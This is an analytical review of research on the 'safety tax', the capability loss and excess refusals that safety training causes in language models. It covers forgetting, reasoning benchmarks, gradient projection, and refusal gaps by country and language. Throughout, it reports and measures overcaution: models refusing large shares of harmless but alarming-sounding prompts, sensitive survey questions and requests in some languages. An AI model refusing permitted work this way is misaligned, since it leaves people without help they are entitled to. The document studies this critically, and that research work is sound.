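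Lin and colleagues treat the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning something new. This can happen whether the network is learning to refuse to help with crimes or to write friendlier emails. They found that stopping training early and limiting how far the weights could change both reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. We would expect the same trade-off from forgetting even if the training had nothing to do with safety.

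InstructGPT also got worse at reading comprehension and translation, without any separate harmlessness training. In Tülu 3, the model trained with safety data was slightly better at reading comprehension than the one trained without it. These results make it risky to attribute OpenLLaMA's whole loss to safety training, though they don't prove that safety training had no effect, because the models and methods differ. To measure how much of the loss came from safety training, Lin and colleagues would need a second model, to serve as P, with the same amount of training on a reward that did not depend on harmfulness.

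### From open models to a proprietary one

Suppose an outsider wants to use the open pairs to estimate the cost for a proprietary model. The calculation has three steps.

The first step is to compute the loss from safety data in each pair. The pairs should share the same tests, because an average that includes translation isn't comparable with one that includes only math. The Tülu comparison and the two OLMo comparisons have six tests in common. In this table, as before, a positive number is a loss.

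| Pair | MMLU | BigBench-Hard | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −1.7 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −0.35 |
| OLMo, Think mix | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +3.7 | −14.0 | −5.2 | −2.92 |
| OLMo, Instruct mix | −1.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +9.2 | −1.0 | +5.7 | +2.25 |

2\. The mean of the three costs is m = −0.34 points, and their standard deviation is s = 2.58 points.

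**3. Compute a prediction interval.** This is the range in which the cost for one new model should fall, if that model resembles the ones in the table. For n pairs it is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that allows for having few pairs. For a 95 percent interval with three pairs, t is 4.30. The result is −0.34 ± 12.8, or from about −13 to +12 points.

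If a proprietary model scores 73 on these tests and its safeguards don't interfere, adding the interval to 73 puts its helpful-only score somewhere between 60 and 85, which is too wide a range to be useful. The mean of −0.34 is not good evidence that safety training doesn't lower scores, because it comes from one small gain, one larger gain and one loss that nearly cancel.

A confidence interval for the mean would be only half as wide, about ±6.4 points, but it wouldn't tell a buyer what they want to know. It describes the average effect of safety training across many models of this kind, and the effect on the buyer's particular model may be well above or below that average.

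The Think model's gain on AlpacaEval probably came from conversation practice, which could be a reason to leave that test out of the calculation. Leaving it out changes the mean to a loss of 0.6 points, with an interval from about −9 to +11, which is still far too wide. It is also bad practice to drop a test after seeing its result.

With ten pairs and the same spread, the interval would still be about ±6 points, and no number of pairs would bring it below ±5. To predict the effect of safety training to within 2 points from ten pairs, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.8. That requires using the same tests and the same share of safety data in every pair, replacing the deleted examples with harmless conversations, and running each model several times.

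Such experiments are fairly cheap. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on their final 8B model in 6 hours with 32 processors. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their cost estimate, that is about $400. Five runs with safety data and five without would cost about $4,000, excluding testing. A single 70B run would cost about $6,400.

### How similar is the proprietary model?

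The formula treats the proprietary model as one more draw from the same group as the open pairs. If the proprietary model differs systematically from those pairs, the interval could be in the wrong place as well as too wide.

The most obvious difference is scale. Proprietary models are usually much stronger than an 8B model, and size seems to affect how much safety training hurts a model. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B models to become comparably safe. Limiting both harmful answers and false refusals was also harder in the smaller models. Small stand-ins will therefore probably overstate how many false refusals safety training adds to a large proprietary model. Bai and colleagues similarly found that training with human feedback lowered the benchmark scores of small models but not large ones.

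A loss in points is also hard to carry over between models of very different ability. The OLMo model's HumanEval score fell from 23.2 to 14.0, which nearly halves its odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). If safety data had the same effect on the odds of a model that scores 98 percent, the score would fall to about 96 percent, a loss of 2 points instead of 9. Nobody knows whether the effect on the odds would stay constant, but assuming that it does is more plausible than assuming a constant loss in points.

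The training recipe should be similar too. All three pairs compare models after SFT alone, while many products go through reinforcement learning afterwards. Even within SFT, the wording of the sample refusals can greatly affect how often a model refuses harmless questions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares several styles by training Llama 3.1 8B on each and asking harmless questions that sound dangerous. With safety examples that simply state a refusal, the model answered 48 percent of the questions after training on 256 examples and only 16 percent after 2,048. With examples that gave only the reason for refusing, it answered 71 percent after either 256 or 1,024. Under both styles, it complied with 6 percent or less of harmful requests. Two developers could therefore block nearly the same share of harmful requests while their models refuse harmless questions at very different rates,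 and an outsider doesn't know which style a proprietary developer used.

Strictness is easier to check, because an outsider can run the same safety tests on the product and the stand-in. Lambert and colleagues did this with several proprietary models of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 91.8, close to the Tülu 3 SFT model's 93.1. GPT-4o mini scored 84.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 69.1, lower than even the Tülu model trained without safety data, so the Tülu experiment covers only models stricter than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

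A strict model and a permissive one can get the same average safety score, because the score combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to some harmless ones. The average can also hide differences between subjects. A product that answers most questions freely but is very cautious about virology could match Tülu 3 on average and still lose far more on legitimate biology work. To estimate that loss, a researcher would have to add virology refusals to the stand-in's training data until it refused about as often as the product, then test both versions of the stand-in on legitimate virology questions.

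## Reasoning models given safety training afterwards

Tülu 3's training mixed safety examples with math, programming and chat, and the model lost almost nothing on ordinary tests. A developer can also train on safety examples alone at the end. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on open reasoning models of the same kind as OLMo 3 Think. In the worst case, the average score on math and science questions fell by almost half.

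### Bare refusals and reasoned refusals

The main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct on examples of long reasoning. Before safety training, it gave harmful answers to 60 percent of harmful questions, so it is a better helpful-only model P than the Tülu version without safety data, which was already fairly cautious.

Huang and colleagues trained each copy of s1.1-32B on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with sample refusals, going through the set five times. In DirectRefusal, the set they made themselves, the reasoning before each refusal is always the same line, "I should not answer this question!" The other set came from SafeChain, a dataset by Jiang and colleagues, in which the reasoning is several paragraphs about why someone might ask, whether the request is legal and who could be hurt.

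The researchers then measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 competition math problems), GPQA (doctoral-level science questions) and MATH-500 (500 mostly easier competition problems). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
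| s1.1-32B (P) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal cost 30.9 points and SafeChain 7.1. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors.

After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B did worse than the chat model it came from, so it lost more than its reasoning training had added. It may have learned to cut its reasoning short on every question, or to refuse harmless ones, since the dataset contained no harmless questions to teach it otherwise. Huang and colleagues don't report how many math problems the model refused or how long it reasoned about them, so we can't tell how much of the 30.9-point loss came from refusals and how much from worse answers.

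The SafeChain loss is smaller, but it probably isn't due to chance in the choice of test questions. It is 38 fewer correct answers out of 728, more than twice the standard error if the runs are independent. But Huang and colleagues report only one training run per dataset, and another run might have shown a larger or smaller loss. Their result also contradicts that of Jiang and colleagues, who had found that training on SafeChain raised some reasoning scores. The difference may come from the data, because Huang and colleagues used only a small sample of harmful questions.

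An example from Huang and colleagues shows how a model can lose ability without becoming safer. They asked for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word", which they count as a harmful question, though it could also be an ordinary translation request. The original s1.1-32B reasoned at length and found the word. After safety training on SafeChain, the model listed other swear words and wrongly concluded that Spanish has no direct equivalent. The moderation model flagged both answers as offensive, and only the version trained on DirectRefusal declined to answer.

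The researchers repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same chat model, this time measuring accuracy only on GPQA.

| Starting model | GPQA cost, DirectRefusal | GPQA cost, SafeChain | Harmful answers before (%) | After DirectRefusal (%) | After SafeChain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 23.2 | 7.1 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2 | 1.0 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
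| LIMO-32B | 14.6 | 8.1 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered LIMO's reasoning score by 8 points without making the model safer. This result doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' description of the "safety tax" as a trade of reasoning for safety.

### Is the loss forgetting?

The usual explanation is the catastrophic forgetting described above for OpenLLaMA. The last stage of training rewards only refusals, so nothing in it preserves the reasoning that the model learned earlier. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, though their results fit it. As with OLMo, the missing control is a copy of the model trained on harmless examples, in this case 1,000 questions with equally short reasoning and answers. If that copy also lost 30 points, the cause would be the abrupt style of the examples rather than the refusals.

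Commercial training may also cause less forgetting than the training in this experiment. Huang and colleagues modeled their two stages on DeepSeek-R1, but they note that DeepSeek's second stage continued to refine the model's reasoning while training it for harmlessness.

The DeepSeek model's loss of only 1 point suggests another factor. SafeChain's reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek-R1 model, so it probably resembled what this model would have written. Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds on the same conjecture and reports that adapting safety data to the target model reduced the loss of reasoning while keeping the safety gain. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, though, the DeepSeek model's harmful answers fell by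 only 9 points, so SafeChain may have changed that model less overall.

Forgetting could also help explain why s1.1-32B was so much less safe than Qwen-32B-Instruct, since training on reasoning could have erased the chat model's refusals, but it is probably not the whole explanation. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares four sizes of Qwen3, whose written reasoning users can switch on and off. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 2 to 9 percentage points without changing any weights, so forgetting can't explain that increase.

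### Taking the conflict out of the update

If safety training does harm by changing weights that other abilities depend on, a developer could try to avoid those changes. This is the idea behind orthogonal gradient projection, which Sun and colleagues tested in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which a small change would raise the model's error on some data fastest. Ordinary training computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The new method adds some steps:

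1. Compute gradients on small batches of general data, for example one batch about helpfulness and one about truthfulness. These are the directions to protect.
2. Make the protected directions perpendicular to each other and of length one, dropping any that are nearly duplicates.
3. Compute the safety gradient as usual.
4. Subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along each protected direction, and update the weights with what remains.
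5. Recompute the protected directions every few updates, because they shift as the model changes.

In symbols, with g as the safety gradient and u₁, u₂ and so on as the protected directions, the model trains on

g̃ = g − Σⱼ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ

where ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ measures how far g points along uⱼ. In a toy model with two weights, let the safety gradient be (3, 4) and the protected direction (1, 0). The overlap is 3, so the model trains on (0, 4). To a first approximation, a small step in that direction leaves the error on the protected data unchanged. Over many steps the approximation can fail, and it never covered abilities that the reference data doesn't represent.

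Sun and colleagues trained two open chat models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT and then DPO, with and without the projection. The table shows how much the scores on each general test dropped relative to the original chat model.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, standard | Qwen2.5 7B, projection | Llama 3.1 8B, standard | Llama 3.1 8B, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 12.4 | 0.4 | 24.0 | 9.6 |
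| AdvGLUE (deliberately tricky wording) | 10.6 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| GPQA | 3.2 | 2.9 | −4.0 | −5.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| MMLU | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| **Mean** | **5.1** | **1.9** | **6.3** | **1.4** |

The projection removed well over half of the average loss, although it lowered Qwen's MMLU score. This is better evidence for forgetting than anything in Huang and colleagues' paper, because the method intervenes on the supposed cause. Qwen also became about as safe as with standard training, so the projection did not work merely by weakening the effect of safety training. On Llama, it may have worked partly that way, since the model scored 45.8 on the WildChat safety test with the projection and 59.4 without it.

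Sun and colleagues say that interference between gradients is only one source of the tax. They also tested chat models, not reasoning models, so their method might not help a model trained on DirectRefusal. In their tests, the projection raised SFT time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data instead took over 4 hours.

### Good reasoning scores, more refusals

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar projection to reasoning models. The method removes part of the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. The team also used reinforcement learning that rewards the model for recognizing harmful intent in its reasoning, and kept giving it math and programming problems throughout.

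On a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average of five math, programming and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On a 14B model, it rose from 73.4 to 73.8. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples with written-out reasoning, and the averages fell to 61.5 and 68.7. Including reasoning in the safety data evidently doesn't guarantee a small loss. The researchers also trained the full 671B DeepSeek-R1, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

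These figures probably understate how much the safety part of the training lowered performance, because the trained models had extra practice at math and programming that the starting models lacked. When the researchers left that practice out, the 7B model scored 90.6 on MATH-500 instead of 93.1. It also scored 90.6 when they kept the practice but left out the projection. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

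A much larger loss appears outside the reasoning tests. *SAVeR²* also reports how often models refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Safety training | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (DeepSeek-R1 distilled model) | 51.7 | 4.7 |
| SafeChain | 59.3 | 2.0 |
| STAR-1 | 94.3 | 35.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1 | 64.7 |
| SAVeR² | 99.0 | 47.7 |
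| SAVeR² with harmless examples added | 96.1 | 22.3 |

The model that lost only 0.7 points on reasoning appears to be the one that refused 47.7 percent of these prompts, because its safety scores match that row exactly. Adding harmless examples to the training data cut refusals by more than half, but the rate was still nearly five times the original.

RealSafe-R1 is a starker case. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made it by training DeepSeek-R1 models on 15,000 safety examples that R1 itself had generated, and claimed no loss of reasoning performance. That may be true, but the model still refuses about two-thirds of harmless questions that sound alarming. SafeChain did not cause this over-refusal, but it also did little to improve safety.

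### Starting during pretraining

Safety work can also begin during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9B-parameter models and varied what the training text contained about AI. In one version, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. The researchers offered each model a choice between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, while the model trained with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time. On scenarios from sources that the researchers had not used for the documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

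All the models then went through the same post-training, including the same safety examples. Afterwards, the ordinary model averaged 49 percent on seven ability tests, and the model given added documents throughout pretraining averaged 45 percent. Two versions that received the documents only late in pretraining averaged 47 percent. Tice and colleagues call this a marginal effect on general capabilities.

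That description seems slightly too favorable. The model trained with the added documents throughout lost 11 points on each of two tests, which covered elementary science and everyday physical reasoning. The late versions lost 6 points on MMLU. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because adding the documents also changed the order of the training data, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat pretraining with different random seeds.

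The added documents teach a model to avoid deception and power-seeking, not to refuse harmful requests, and every model in the comparison also had refusal training. The loss of 2 to 4 points is therefore not P − W, but is in addition to any loss from refusal training. A comparison that starts after pretraining would miss it.

### Can the cost be predicted from an angle?

Researchers could use Young's geometric theory, introduced above, to predict before safety training which abilities it will weaken. They would rank the abilities by their squared cosines, and those with the highest values should lose the most.

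The theory also explains why projection might work. With a fixed amount of change to the model, the share of the maximum safety gain available at no cost to an ability is

√(1 − τ)

where τ is the squared cosine. At 60 degrees the share is 87 percent. A developer who avoids the ability's direction can therefore have most of the safety for free, even when the two directions overlap quite a bit.

The squared cosine is a flawed predictor of losses because squaring removes the sign. Under Young's definitions, a step toward safety changes an ability in proportion to the cosine itself. The ability improves at 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5, and declines at 120 degrees, where it is −0.5. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases, so a researcher would also need the sign to know whether to expect a loss or a gain.

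Young also predicts that the tax will shrink as models grow for abilities such as arithmetic and translation, which Young expects to overlap with safety only because a small model has to pack many concepts into limited space. The tax should level off above zero where the subject itself overlaps with safety, as in chemistry and in persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation. If this is right, safety training will still make larger models less useful for legitimate chemistry.

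Young ran no experiments, and no direct test of these predictions appears to have been published. The nearest evidence is in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which studies steering, a technique that pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction while it runs. In one case study, two steering methods reduced the model's abilities by different amounts, and the difference was consistent with how much each method overlapped with ability-related directions. But *FaithSteer-BENCH* concludes that such measurements are "informative but not decisive". Steering also does not change the model's weights, so its effects may differ from those of training.

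All three of Huang and colleagues' ability tests were reasoning tests, so they can't show that reasoning suffers more than other abilities. Young cites them for that claim, which the theory could explain. MATH-500 lost the most points under DirectRefusal (42.8) and the fewest under SafeChain (4.2), although both started from the same model. If the angles in the starting model determined the ranking, it should have been the same both times. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the SafeChain losses are small and AIME has only 30 problems. Giving each dataset its own safety direction would also reconcile the theory with the scores, but then no one could compute the angles without knowing the dataset.

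The projection experiments also give reason to doubt that an angle measured before training stays accurate for long. When Sun and colleagues computed the protected directions only once, Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.5, no better than without projection. When they updated the directions regularly, it was 3.4. Their directions are in the weights and Young's are in the model's internal representations, so the two could behave differently.

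### What this means for a closed model

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the loss depends on how developers train and test, and that researchers should measure it each time rather than assume it is unavoidable. The experiments here support the second view. Of two recipes that stopped nearly all harmful answers, one lowered scores by 31 points and the other by less than 1, though the models and tests differed.

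An outsider's estimate for a proprietary model therefore depends heavily on which safety training recipe they assume the developer used. Suppose a closed reasoning model scores 73 percent on a math test. To estimate its helpful-only score, the outsider could apply the change in the odds of a correct answer from one of the MATH-500 experiments. The helpful-only score would be about 97 percent if the developer's recipe resembled DirectRefusal, 81 percent if it resembled SafeChain, and about 72 percent if it resembled SAVeR².

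The score of 73 doesn't help an outsider choose among them. The choice depends on whether the sample refusals included reasoning, who or what wrote those refusals, how many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones were in the data, and whether math training continued during the safety training. Proprietary developers describe their safety training in outline, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but they generally don't publish these details.

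The figure of 97 is the least plausible. A developer whose model lost half its math score in ten minutes of training would notice before release and change the recipe, so commercial products have probably avoided such losses on well-known benchmarks. This reasoning is much weaker for refusals, because a developer that checked only math, programming and general knowledge could release a model like SAVeR² and believe that its safety training had done almost no damage.

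## Uneven costs: refusals by country and language

Good reasoning scores can hide refusals, as they did with SAVeR². An average can also hide losses that fall mainly on people who ask about certain countries or write in certain languages. To look for such losses, one research group compared refusals of sensitive and benign survey questions, a method that also works on proprietary models. Another group compared open models with versions that rarely refuse, in several languages.

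### Sensitive questions against benign ones

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) put 864 survey questions to 26 models. People in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa had already answered these questions. In the main version of the test, the model had to answer as a resident of one of those countries, for example by rating from 1 to 10 how justifiable violence against other people is.

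Zahraei and colleagues classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, gender roles and religion, and 47 as benign, such as how important family is. Instruction-tuned models, meaning those that had finished post-training, refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of the benign ones. The researchers call this difference of 11.5 percentage points the safety tax. It reached 37.6 points in the worst model.

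This estimate needs no base model or helpful-only model, because the benign questions show how often a model declines for reasons other than safety. Let r be a refusal rate, with W and P for the safety-trained and helpful-only models as before, and s and b for the sensitive and benign questions. Then

r_W(s) − r_W(b) = [r_W(s) − r_P(s)] + [r_P(s) − r_P(b)] − [r_W(b) − r_P(b)]

The first bracket is the refusals that safety training added on sensitive questions, which is what we want to measure. The estimate is right if a helpful-only model would decline sensitive and benign questions equally often and safety training adds no refusals of benign ones.

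Safety training probably adds a few refusals of benign questions. Three annotators relabeled five of the questions that had been labeled benign, and they didn't unanimously call any of them benign. One of the five was "Do you believe in hell?" If models refuse such questions out of caution, the estimate is too low because it subtracts refusals that it should count.

It is harder to say whether a helpful-only model would decline both sets equally often, because models also decline when they don't know the answer. Zahraei and colleagues found 71 questions that AI raters considered low in sensitivity but that models often refused, apparently for lack of ability. Too many of these in the benign set would lower the estimate, and questions beyond the models' ability in the sensitive set would raise it. Several base and SFT versions give some support to the assumption of equal rates, since they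 left many sensitive questions unanswered but did not show the gap between sensitive and benign ones.

The refusal counts also contain errors. A small AI model did much of the labeling, and when three people reviewed 500 responses it had labeled as refusals, they found a real answer in 136. Often the model being tested had said that it lacked survey data but then given a number. Correcting the labels reduced the average gap across all 26 models, including the base and partly trained ones, from 7.3 to 6.2 points. For FANAR, a model built for Arabic, the gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points.

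### Training stages and model size

The published stages of OLMo 3 show when the refusals appeared. In this table for the 32B model, accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the survey average, as a fraction of the answer scale's length.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused (%) | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5 | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6 | 0.670 |
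| Final Instruct model | 35.7 | 0.667 |

Refusals rose by 15 points from the base model to the final model, but by 26 points from the SFT model to the final model. The increase from the base model is smaller because much of its failure to answer disappeared once it learned to follow instructions.

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the refusals to DPO. However, DPO added 9 points to this model's refusal rate, while the last training stage added 17. The data listed for the 7B Instruct model's last stage included no safety data. If this model's last stage was similar, many of the new refusals came from training that wasn't aimed at safety.

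DPO also widened the gap in Tülu 3 without making the remaining answers less accurate. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Tülu 3 that appeared on 28.6 percent of the sensitive questions and none of the benign ones. The pattern was present after DPO and in the final model, but they don't report the same test for the SFT version, so DPO may not have created it. They found no such clear pattern in OLMo 3 or Llama 3.1.

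Larger models did not consistently have larger or smaller gaps. Across 17 safety-trained models of known size, the Spearman rank correlation between size and gap was 0.169 (p = 0.517). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.6. The models also come from different developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. Within OLMo 3, the 32B model had a gap of 25.3 points and the 7B model had a gap of 9.8. Within Gemma 3, Google's open family, the 12B model refused fewer sensitive questions than the 4B or the 27B.

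Other tests of harmless requests gave similar results. In *FalseReject* (2025), the 1B Llama 3.2 complied with 78 percent of requests and the 405B Llama 3.1 with only 56 percent. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models a persona and asked them to judge texts, and found that refusals depended more on the choice of model than on its size. On judgments of offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the time, while the smaller but newer Llama 3 8B refused 23 percent of the time. These results weaken the expectation, based on Meta's experience with Llama 3, that small stand-ins would overstate a large model's false refusals. An outsider has no good basis for adjusting a refusal estimate up or down for model size.

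### Would the refused questions have had good answers?

Zahraei and colleagues looked for evidence that the models could have answered the questions they refused. When a model begins to refuse, it still assigns a probability to each number on the answer scale. The researchers calculated the answer those probabilities implied and compared it with the survey average.

On the 29 sensitive questions, the implied answers were slightly closer to the survey in refused cases than in answered ones, by 0.025 on the accuracy scale (p = 0.025), or about a fifth of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. On a broader set of 222 questions that AI raters considered sensitive, the average difference disappeared, although the full spread of probabilities was still closer to the survey in refused cases. So some models probably could have answered the refused questions about as well as the others. Accuracy on sensitive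 questions was low overall, though. Instruction-tuned models averaged 0.66, equivalent to missing by 3 points on a ten-point scale.

An outsider can get similar evidence by rewording the question. Refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1 to 17.6 percent across all 26 models when the researchers asked how an average person from the country would answer, instead of asking the model to be that person. For example, GPT-4o-mini refused to say how much it trusted people of another religion when it was told to answer as a Tunisian. When asked about the average Tunisian, it answered 3 on a four-point scale, close to the survey average of 2.9. The published examples are all this accurate, so they are much better than the typical answer.

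Models refused 35.2 percent of sensitive questions about Palestine, the highest rate for any country, but their answers about Palestine were also the most accurate. Their answers about Algeria were the least accurate, 19.8 points behind. Zahraei and colleagues describe that gap as a cost of refusals falling on Algeria, but it is a gap in the accuracy of the answers models did give, so safety training may have had little to do with it.

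Two of the 26 models were proprietary, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones. The researchers conclude from this that the tax depends on the training recipe and is not inevitable. That may be right, but the estimate is too rough to establish it for GPT-5. If GPT-5 had refused one more sensitive question for every country, the difference would have shifted by 3.4 points and changed sign. GPT-5 may also give guarded answers that don't count as refusals.

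### The same requests in several languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure declines in answer quality as well as refusals. They compared four open models with public versions of the same models that had most of the refusal behavior removed. Both versions answered the same harmless requests that sound harmful, which were translated from English and included 100 from each of three test sets. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more useful, seeing each pair in both orders.

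They measure how much usefulness the model lost to safety training by the win rate of the version without refusals. A win rate of 50 means the two versions were equally useful, and a higher one means safety training made the model less useful. The table gives the average over the three test sets, with Qwen3's written reasoning switched off.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
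|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |
| **Mean gap to English** | **+0.6** | **+10.9** | **+19.3** | **−10.3** |

In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, refusals affect people who write in other languages more than English speakers. Llama 3.3 shows almost no average gap, and in Qwen3 refusals affect English speakers the most. These results don't support Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that refusals consistently affect people who write in other languages more.

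They argue that the exception arises because Qwen3's safety training often fails to take effect outside English. This does happen in some models. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 prompts in English but only 7 percent in Somali. But Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7 percent of harmful requests in both English and Thai, and its cost in Thai was still 12 points lower. Qwen3 may instead be less overcautious in Thai.

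On the hardest of the three test sets, refusals accounted for most of the performance lost to safety training. Gemma refused 22 percent of requests in English and 53 percent in Vietnamese, while the version without refusals declined none. That version beat Gemma in 24 percent of comparisons in English and 54 percent in Vietnamese. If it won every comparison in which Gemma refused, then the judge nearly always preferred the safety-trained Gemma when both answered, and the version without refusals won only 2 or 3 percent of those comparisons.

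On the other two sets, refusals explain much less of the difference between languages, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the rest to less informative answers. They asked GPT-4.1 to classify the judge's reasons, and the usual reason was that the preferred answer was more practical or covered more. But those labels describe whichever answer won, and the safety-trained version usually won on these tests, so they can't show that safety training made answers less informative.

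### Does removing refusals bring back the helpful-only model?

The researchers give sensible reasons for using these altered models as stand-ins. Base models are unsuitable, helpful-only versions are unavailable, and removing the refusals required no training on new examples, which might have changed the answers in other ways.

Even so, the results are some way from P. Llama's altered version gave unsafe answers to only about a third of harmful requests, so it still had much of its safety training. The altered versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 did give unsafe answers most of the time, but they scored almost 4 points lower than the originals on ordinary multilingual tests. Call such a stand-in P′. On any one test,

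P′ − W = (P − W) − (P − P′)

so damage done by removing the refusals makes the cost look too low. It could also explain why so many win rates in the table are below 50. Habits of vagueness or caution that remain in both versions don't appear in the difference at all.

Comparisons between languages can still be valid despite this problem, because damage that is equal in every language roughly cancels out. Yoon and colleagues checked for unequal damage by giving the original and altered versions ordinary requests that should not trigger safety training. On these requests, Qwen2.5's gap to English disappeared, as it should if safety training caused it. Gemma's fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, which suggests that about a third of its gap had another cause. One possible cause is answer length. Gemma's altered version wrote noticeably shorter answers than the original in English but not in the other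 languages, and when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the 19.3-point gap fell to 13.3.

Removing refusals can damage a smaller model much more in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) rated the correctness of Llama answers from 1 to 5 before and after refusals were removed. The 8B model improved slightly in English, from 4.48 to 4.67, but fell from 4.10 to 2.90 in Italian and from 3.56 to 2.50 in Polish. The 70B model lost at most 0.1 in either Italian or Polish. An outsider who uses a small model like this as a stand-in for the base model could therefore miss real damage from safety training in Italian.

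Yoon and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, using a method that didn't rely on removing refusals. They trained both versions on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One version also received 20,000 harmless instructions in several languages, while the other received 20,000 English safety examples based on OLMo 3's recipe. This is close to a true P − W comparison, and it includes the harmless replacement data that the OLMo experiments lacked.

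The version without safety data won 57.9 percent of comparisons in English and 39.5 to 43.8 percent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The altered Qwen3 32B had also shown the largest loss in English, and the researchers take this agreement as support for their method. The agreement supports the method for Qwen3, but it doesn't confirm the opposite pattern in Gemma and Qwen2.5. In the paper's best-controlled experiment, English speakers lost the most. Training mainly on English safety examples may make a model overly cautious mainly in English.

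### Repeating the tests on a closed model

An outsider without a model's weights can't remove its refusals, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. Outsiders also can't estimate the gap from the open models. Applying the earlier prediction formula to the four mean gaps gives a range from about −40 to +51 points for a new model, so it doesn't even predict which language group is affected more.

But the outsider could send the same translated requests to the closed model and count its refusals in each language. For measuring refusals, this may be nearly as good as using a stand-in. The altered models refused no more than 5 percent of requests on the hardest test set in any language, so subtracting their refusals barely changes the result.

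*HealMed* (2026) measured how often four proprietary models refused medical questions in nine languages. In 400 answers per language, GPT-4o refused 2 percent of the questions in Zulu (eight refusals), 1.5 percent in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These were ordinary medical questions, so the results are weak evidence of how language affects refusals of requests nearer the limits of what a model will answer.

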